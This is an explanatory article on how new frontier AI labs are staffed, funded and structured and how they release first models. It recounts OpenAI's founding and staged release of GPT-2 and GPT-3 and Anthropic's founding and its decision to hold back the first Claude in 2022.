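# New frontier AI labs: their founding teams and first limited releases

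## What a new frontier lab needs, and how a first model reaches users

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains, or is set up to train, general AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general model handles many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing programs, whereas earlier AI systems typically did one job each. Some frontier labs are independent companies, such as OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021), while others belong to much larger firms. The research group Epoch AI listed five top frontier developers whose chip use it set out to estimate: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

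Investors and the press use the word "neolabs" for the wave of research-led start-ups that began in 2024. Radical Ventures, which invests in the field, defines a neolab as a start-up "focused on long-term technical breakthroughs", typically with founders from leading industrial labs or universities. Fortune (2026) describes neolabs as a new generation of frontier labs following the success of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Radical's definition is safer because it does not require a model, and many neolabs only intend to become frontier labs. Most of the 119 that the venture firm Leonis Capital counted have no revenue and some have no product, according to Founder Park's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese edition of the firm's report.

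People dispute where the frontier begins, even for labs that have models. One common test is how many floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, a training run uses. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its dataset to pass that threshold was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below the threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now proposes a threshold ten times lower. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, a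 compute threshold alone would miss some of the best models. A capability threshold would include them, but someone has to test the model first, which is often impossible with a new lab.

### Making a first model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. A program shows it text with the next token (a word or piece of a word) hidden, compares the model's guess with the real token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The average error that remains is the pretraining loss. After pretraining, the model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly.

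Post-training makes the model useful. The lab trains it further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which sets it tasks and strengthens behaviour that leads to results approved by people or automatic checks. This stage can matter a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test set-ups differed somewhat, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

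Compute, meaning the chips and chip time that all this uses, is usually the largest bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn arithmetic into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip-hours a training run needs are its total FLOP divided by the chip's peak FLOP per second, by utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chip reaches in practice), and by 3,600 to convert seconds to hours. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second takes about 112 million chip-hours, which cost $225 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour for pretraining, which gives a range of roughly $120 million to $560 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's own estimates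 up to July 2026, which count hardware wear and energy instead of rent. The most expensive run in those estimates also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

To finish the $225 million run in 100 days, a lab would need about 47,000 chips running continuously. It could rent fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI's model limits how long a run can usefully last. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a slow run, so a lab that started later with better ones would eventually overtake the first lab.

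The final run is also the smaller part of a lab's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text that AI models write) and models it never released. In accounts from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of this spending, respectively. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the pattern held across firms of very different sizes.

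Those experiments are why a new lab wants people who have done the work before. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab has to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly pretraining run. The same article cites Grok 4 as a warning. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals; some suspect that it lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. Someone who saw experiments fail at an older lab knows which ideas to skip, and little of that knowledge is published. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of which were released without their training code.

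Research staff are expensive. In a study of earlier frontier models, Epoch AI estimated that they accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for a few per cent. Z.ai, a smaller company, had $312 million in expenses in the first half of 2025. By Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts, $183 million of that went on research compute and $72 million on staff.

Data costs are harder to estimate. Raw web text costs little to collect, but labs spend money on cleaning it, licensing text that is not free to use, and paying specialists to write or grade examples for post-training. Careful data work can replace some compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), and credits careful pruning, removal of duplicates and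 curation. That is encouraging for a small lab, although matching a large model on several benchmarks does not mean matching it in general.

### Paying for it before there is revenue

A lab that has no product yet raises money by selling shares. Its first substantial sale is the seed round, which in most industries raises a few million dollars. Seed rounds at neolabs vary widely. Adaption Labs raised $50 million, Fortune reported in February 2026. Discovery Loop, the company of former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion with 43 staff, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which cites the Financial Times.

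Press reports usually pair the sum with a valuation, which can be pre-money or post-money. The pre-money valuation is what investors say the company is worth before their cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds the cash. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* describes talks over a $175 million round at a $1 billion valuation. If the $1 billion is pre-money, the company is worth $1.175 billion afterwards and the new investors own 14.9% of it. If it is post-money, they own 17.5%, and investors valued the founders' idea and team at $825 million.

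Investors cannot derive such a figure from sales. The Leonis report compares neolabs with biotechnology start-ups, which also spend money for years before anyone knows whether the science works. But a drug company goes through clinical trial phases with defined endpoints and regulatory review, and investors reprice it at each phase. A neolab has no equivalent, so investors look at who founded it, who agreed to join and how eagerly other investors are bidding. According to the report, strong demand in one round can then become an argument for a higher price in the next. Such a valuation is decent evidence of demand for the team, but very little evidence about a model.

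Some investors are also suppliers. The chip maker Nvidia backed the $110 million round of Noeri, a lab with Stanford professors among its founders (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Cloud companies do the same on a larger scale. In April 2026, according to InterCapital, Amazon committed a further $25 billion to Anthropic, $5 billion at once and the rest tied to milestones, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates from reported 2025 accounts that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. An investor that gets part of its investment back as orders can be less sure about the lab than a fund that can profit only from its shares.

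Founders usually earn their shares over time, an arrangement called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, they earn nothing for the first twelve months, then a quarter of their shares at once, and the rest in monthly instalments. A founder granted 20% of the company who leaves after eighteen months would keep three eighths of the grant, or 7.5% of the company before later funding rounds dilute it, and return the rest to the company. Vesting gives founders a reason to stay, though a rival with enough money can compensate them for the shares they would give up by leaving.

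The title "co-founder" is no guide to any of this, because a company can give it to someone at any time and with any number of shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver launched in London early in 2026, took on six "cofounders" months later.

### Legal forms

A lab's legal form determines who can invest and whom the directors answer to. A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work and pay good salaries, but it cannot sell shares or distribute profit, which makes a training run of several hundred million dollars very hard to fund. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company, so it can sell shares, but its charter names a public purpose that its directors must balance against shareholders' returns. Anthropic and Discovery Loop both have this form. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, only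 shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that balance.

In an ordinary company, the directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and founders who want to keep control often hold shares with extra votes. A division of a larger firm, such as Google DeepMind, doesn't need a seed round because the parent funds it from other revenue. The parent also makes the final decision on what the division releases and when.

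### The ladder of release

Once a lab has a model, it has to decide who can use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the usual choice between open and closed with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The levels below adapt this scale to a new lab and include one for the demonstrations it gives while raising money.

| Step | Who can use the model | Who can test it | Can the lab reverse the step? |
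|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Staff, and any outside evaluators the lab lets in | Yes |
| Investor demonstration | Usually staff, with investors watching | Investors, mostly on tasks the lab has picked | Yes |
| Early access | Users the lab invites or approves | Those users, within whatever terms they accept | Yes, by closing accounts; users keep the outputs |
| Waitlist | Applicants, as the lab admits them | A wider and less hand-picked group | Yes, in the same way |
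| Open API | Anyone who signs up and accepts the terms | Anyone with an account, from the outside only | Partly: access can end, but outputs are already in circulation |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, under a licence | Anyone, including by opening the model up and altering it | No |

Early access is also called private beta, closed alpha or preview. The industry groups early access and waitlists under the term "limited release", in which the lab chooses the users. In a staged release, the lab moves through several steps or several sizes of model, pausing between them to watch what happens. An API lets other people's programs use a model that stays on the lab's computers. Labs often open a public chatbot at the same step as the API.

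A lab can keep a model internal for months. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the company's best public model. When labs do release models, they most often do so through an API. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out that way, with unrestricted downloadable weights second.

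The main argument for releasing a model only through an API is that the developer keeps control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for this "structured access", which lets the developer enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut people off. But a rival can still collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which researchers call distillation, and it keeps those answers even if the developer later closes its accounts. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way.

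A lab loses all control over a model's weights once it publishes them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes models whose weights anyone may download from fully open releases, which also include the source code, the training data and the remaining documentation. Most "open" models are of the first kind and are more accurately called open-weight. Some labs approve each applicant before allowing a download, but this restriction fails as soon as one approved user shares the file.

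### Benchmark scores and other claims

A first release nearly always comes with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score is typically the percentage of tasks the model got right under particular conditions. These include the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools available and how long the model may work. Changing any of them changes the score, so figures from two labs are comparable only if the conditions match. A score can also be too high because the questions were in the training data, which is called contamination. A model that scores well on tidy tasks may still do poorly on messy ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch staff tried on their own work in November 2026 met the standard they expect of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's combined index.

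Benchmarks test claims about capability, but new labs make at least four other kinds of claim. How far outsiders can check these depends on the model's stage of release. Speed, usually given in tokens per second, is easy to measure through an API, but it depends on the lab's hardware and the number of people using the service as well as on the model. Safety claims rest on tests of what the model refuses to do or can be tricked into doing. The lab often reports these tests in a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, tests and known faults. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat some of the tests.

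Claims about cost need more care. The price of using a model is public once the API opens, but even a large price cut may be ordinary. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a lab that matches last year's leader at a tenth of the price has roughly kept up with the trend. If a lab gives the training cost of only its final run, it may be leaving out three quarters or more of what it spent on research computing, based on Denain and Wu's figures.

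The hardest claim for outsiders to check is that a lab's method is new. A lab may say that it has found a new architecture or a better way to learn, but users of an API see only answers, which a conventional model might also have produced. Weights reveal the architecture but not how the lab trained the model. To check the training method, an outsider needs the code and the data, or a paper detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.

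## OpenAI: a nonprofit start and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted its founding statement, which described its research as "free from financial obligations". The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Neither was an AI researcher. Fortune (2015) reported that the research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI.

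Four more researchers, all finishing a doctorate or just past one, came from universities: Andrej Karpathy from Stanford, John Schulman from Berkeley, Durk Kingma from Amsterdam and Wojciech Zaremba from New York University. The engineers Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata completed the founding team. In 2015 nobody had yet trained a large general language model, so the founders could not hire for that experience. They looked for research talent, and bid against Google and Facebook for it.

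### Pay, pledges and a change of legal form

The mission helped with recruiting. Zaremba told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers worth two or three times his market value. But emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that the founders worried about pay from the start. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Brockman listed the terms so far as $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator for the founding team, and $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000 for new recruits. Musk replied that they should offer more.

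OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 lists $1.9 million in pay for Sutskever. The organisation spent about $11 million that year, including more than $7 million on staff, which was far more than it spent on compute.

A group that included LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015). Fortune called the money "donated", but most of it never arrived. In 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI published a November 2015 email in which Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". Musk also promised to cover whatever others did not provide. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90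 million from everyone else, in total roughly a seventh of the pledge.

At first this hardly mattered, because the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the early years. By 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for compute. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of a new for-profit company, control its board and be its chief executive, and the others refused. Musk left the board in February 2018. Karpathy had already moved to Tesla. Musk disputes OpenAI's account and accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose.

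In March 2019, the remaining leaders created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The company could sell shares to investors and offer them to employees. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

In another email from the lawsuit, Sutskever told Musk in January 2016 that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed.

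### GPT-2, in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, less than a month before it unveiled the capped-profit company. It had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the text of 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had voted for. Unlike earlier models, GPT-2 could continue a prompt with reasonably coherent text for a page or more, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable.

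In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It also withheld the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second size of the model.

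| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, a model-sharing contract |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, a stronger detector |

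(The first announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI also had motives other than preventing misuse. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, Shevlane quotes a senior member of OpenAI who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". This person argued that progress was quick and that a field that had never practised holding anything back would not be ready when it had to. Colleagues had also warned against releasing the model before the American elections of November 2018. Then, in January 2019, Google researchers wrote that a related design might generate long, realistic articles. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to set the terms of the discussion first. According to this account, the decision was partly practice for later models, which could be worthwhile even if GPT-2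 turned out to be fairly harmless.

Four American institutions received access to the larger models before the public did. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon studied bias in the models, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect their output. OpenAI published its standard contract, which allowed partners to use the model only for approved, non-commercial research. Partners had to report every four weeks and give OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The contract tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

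A lab that chooses its own testers can later deny them access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led by Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that testers would not fear losing it after publishing unflattering results.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents the evidence from those nine months. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, and the rest came mainly from OpenAI's partners.

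Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran the credibility studies. In the first, a person picked the best of the model's outputs, as a propagandist might. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

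The follow-up had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

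The average was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The last two did not differ significantly. Of the full model's 200 readers, 19 gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Many explained away errors because the story seemed plausible.

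OpenAI cited the small gap between the top two models as a reason to publish the largest. That is reasonable, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public, but this argument gets easier to make with each release because the previous model becomes the baseline. The larger increase in credibility came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up the automated study. That study also used a single news story as its prompt and had no human-written articles for comparison.

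Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than the headline accuracy rates suggest. OpenAI tested its detectors on an even mix of human and machine text, so guessing would be right half the time. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs detected the smallest model's output with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%. Limiting the models to the 40 most likely next words, which makes their text more predictable, raised these figures to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by retraining the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the full GPT-2. Its accuracy fell below 90% on passages shorter than about 70 words, a length that includes many social media posts.

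Even 95% accuracy is low for a platform that has to check every post. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five in every six flagged posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need at least 99.9% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and data about the accounts that post.

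Researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, and it produced propaganda that was fairly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this propaganda but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. Because false alarms were so rare, an investigator would have grounds to suspect an account if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of its posts.

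To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate groups. It found people discussing misuse, a handful of explicit plans, and no working code. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. This is decent evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse GPT-2, but poor evidence about intelligence services or organised criminals, who would not discuss their plans on a forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also mention that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

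### The critics, and the students who rebuilt it

Much of the anger in February was about publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, according to The Next Web, and some reporters had used the full model before any independent academic could. One outlet ran a headline telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. François Chollet, the creator of a popular machine-learning library, called the release a fear-mongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported.

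The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a serious risk assessment, while withholding what others needed to make one. It also rejected the company's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a manufacturer about a flaw and staying silent until there is a fix. GPT-2 had no manufacturer to warn, no fix to wait for and no date for full release. EFF was right that OpenAI had no plan in February, but OpenAI later met part of the criticism. It adopted stages in May, published its evidence in August and released the full model in November, though it published only part of the training data.

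Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that secrecy would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while barely slowing malicious users, who could rebuild the model from the published paper. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident the model would do more good than harm, and that the company was considering giving vetted researchers access. The four partnerships that followed did little for ordinary students, and OpenAI conceded that negotiating each contract separately would not scale.

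Two essays took the argument further. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. He argued that keeping uranium from people makes them safer, but a deceptive tool loses much of its power once everyone knows about it, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang thought that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a date.

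Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that people have always relied on writing far more than on photographs to communicate. Zelikman worried less about long fake articles than about floods of short comments simulating public support, which don't need to stay coherent for long. Zelikman still expected copies within months and conceded that governments and large companies could build their own, so the case for withholding the model depended on what others would do with the extra time.

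Researchers outside OpenAI soon built their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept it private after talking to other researchers, and it had also turned out weaker than the original. In August two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, published the weights of their own full-size version, partly because they thought such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud compute, which Google had provided, at about $50,000 and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

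Both sides could claim some support from this. OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its secrecy did little to stop capable teams. Yet nobody had publicly released a model of that size before August. OpenAI's decision delayed a public release by about six months, mainly because other researchers chose to wait. The students' training data has stayed in use longer than their model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month. Karpathy later reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

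Jack Clark, who had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on it in a 2024 essay quoted in *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024). He had come to see a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing and severity are so hard to predict. By then, Clark and two of the other six people who signed the GPT-2 announcement had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

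### GPT-3: access by application

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and on 11 June opened an API to it as a private beta. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI set no schedule for publishing the weights. It gave three reasons for choosing an API: it would bring in money for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse after release. OpenAI had given up that ability with each version of GPT-2 by publishing the weights.

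VentureBeat reported that several companies had tried the API before the launch, including Reddit, the education company Quizlet and the legal-research firm Casetext. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of the GPT-2 partners, had also tried it. Everyone else had to apply, and OpenAI (2020) invited requests from people who wanted to add the model to a product, build something new with it, or help explore its strengths and limits. OpenAI would admit only "qualified" customers, and use was free for the first two months.

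Applicants had to explain their intended use, and OpenAI reviewed each product again before its developer could offer it to the public. OpenAI promised to cut off access for plainly harmful uses such as harassment, spam and faked public support. Brockman told Fortune (2020) that users needed "no machine learning expertise". This made the product easier to sell, but it also removed a barrier that had kept amateurs in 2019 from doing much harm.

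Admission was slow at first. In July, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants, many of whom posted their most striking results online. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, which produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI figures that VentureBeat later repeated. On 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the launch, OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist for developers in supported countries, crediting better safeguards.

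The private beta let OpenAI see what people did with the model, which it could not do by monitoring forums. Outsiders could not see this, nor could they examine the model's weights or retrain it as freely as the Middlebury researchers had retrained GPT-2. An API also limits how people use a model only while the weights stay secret. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.

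OpenAI kept the application list for some later products and dropped it for others. Applicants for Codex, its 2021 programming model, filled in a form asking for their name, GitHub profile and a description of their planned project, according to ZDNet's *OpenAI says 'Hello, World!' with private beta for Codex code generation tool*. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was open from the start to anyone in a supported country who signed up. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety. After GPT-2, the company did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025. Selective early access continues, including in the GPT-5.6 preview that the government requested, but releasing a model's weights one size at a time largely ended with GPT-2.

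## Anthropic: a group departure and a model held back in 2022

Much of the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 left OpenAI at about the same time. Dario Amodei, the vice president for research, resigned late in 2020 with six senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in January 2021. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that seven more OpenAI employees joined soon afterwards.

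The seven cofounders had worked on large language models and on their risks. Dario Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and Sam McCandlish had led a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its developers add parameters, data and compute. In that paper, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Chris Olah worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, was vice president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark was policy director. Few groups outside OpenAI had comparable experience of training a model as large as GPT-3, or as good a basis for predicting how much a bigger budget would improve one.

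Ben Mann, who helped develop GPT-3, left OpenAI with the group and has worked at Anthropic since its founding, also has a claim to be a cofounder. The company called him one in October 2026, but its share prospectus that month named only the other seven, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. All eight were still at the company when it listed its shares in November 2026. The seven named founders each held between 237 million and 241 million shares. Such an even split is unusual and may have prevented some of the quarrels that break up founding teams.

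### Why they left

The founders usually describe leaving OpenAI as a research decision. In a March 2022 interview quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Dario Amodei said the group had already been trying at OpenAI to make a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasoning behind that bet. Some dangers may appear only in models near human ability, so researchers can't study them in small ones. Some safety methods also work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Safety researchers therefore need models near the frontier, although Anthropic acknowledged that building them may speed up the technology those researchers worry about.

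That explains why safety researchers would want to work at a frontier lab, but not why the group left OpenAI, which already was one. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman. Someone who had talked with Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted both Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei told Perrigo only that the cofounders trusted one another, and declined to comment on the rest of OpenAI.

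A Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey, carried by To Vima, also describes struggles over power and credit. According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence over the language-model projects and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. The two had also disagreed about whether OpenAI might one day sell human-level AI to governments, which Amodei found unacceptable. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left after they failed. The report relied on three people familiar with the attempt.

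These accounts are compatible, because if the founders thought the wrong people were in charge of a dangerous technology, a fight over who ran the language models was also a fight about safety. Most of the evidence comes from one side or from unnamed people, though some of it was recorded at the time. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. The group did not leave in order to stop building larger models, and it had trained one of its own by the middle of 2022.

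### The first $704 million

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. The other investors included Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tallinn and Moskovitz had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and quantitative reasoning. Its members took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. Anthropic had no product, and Amodei said it expected to focus on research for the time being.

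In April 2022, Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, raised $580 million in a much larger second round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and his associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Perrigo puts FTX's investment at $500 million, which would be 86% of the round.

FTX went bankrupt that November, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Anthropic lost its largest backer, and the shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to repay the exchange's customers. The estate sold most of them to a group of investors in March 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a reported price of $884 million for a roughly 8% stake, though that sum may cover only the March sale. Either way, the estate recovered more than FTX had paid.

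### The Claude that stayed inside

Anthropic dates the training of the first Claude to spring 2022, while Perrigo writes that the company had just finished training it that summer. About 50 people worked there at the time. In *Anthropic*, Singh (2026) describes a debate on the company's internal chat about whether to release Claude. Some employees feared that a successful release would lead other labs to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei decided to keep the model internal and continue safety testing.

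Anthropic first explained this at length in *Core views on AI safety*, in March 2023. It wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research, did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and tried to be careful about demonstrating what frontier models could do. It had begun deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. In a February 2026 podcast reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had worried about setting off "an arms race". The two explanations are consistent, because an impressive demonstration might start such a race, but Amodei gave the second one knowing that ChatGPT had started one.

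The first outside users got access through a closed alpha. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, Anthropic ran a closed beta in late 2022, after which Notion, Quora, DuckDuckGo, Robin AI and AssemblyAI tested Claude. Quora offered Claude in its chat app, Poe, so some ordinary users could try the model before its formal launch. Notion built it into a writing assistant, and DuckDuckGo used Anthropic's technology to answer search queries from Wikipedia and other sources. Robin AI used it to assess contract clauses and suggest new wording.

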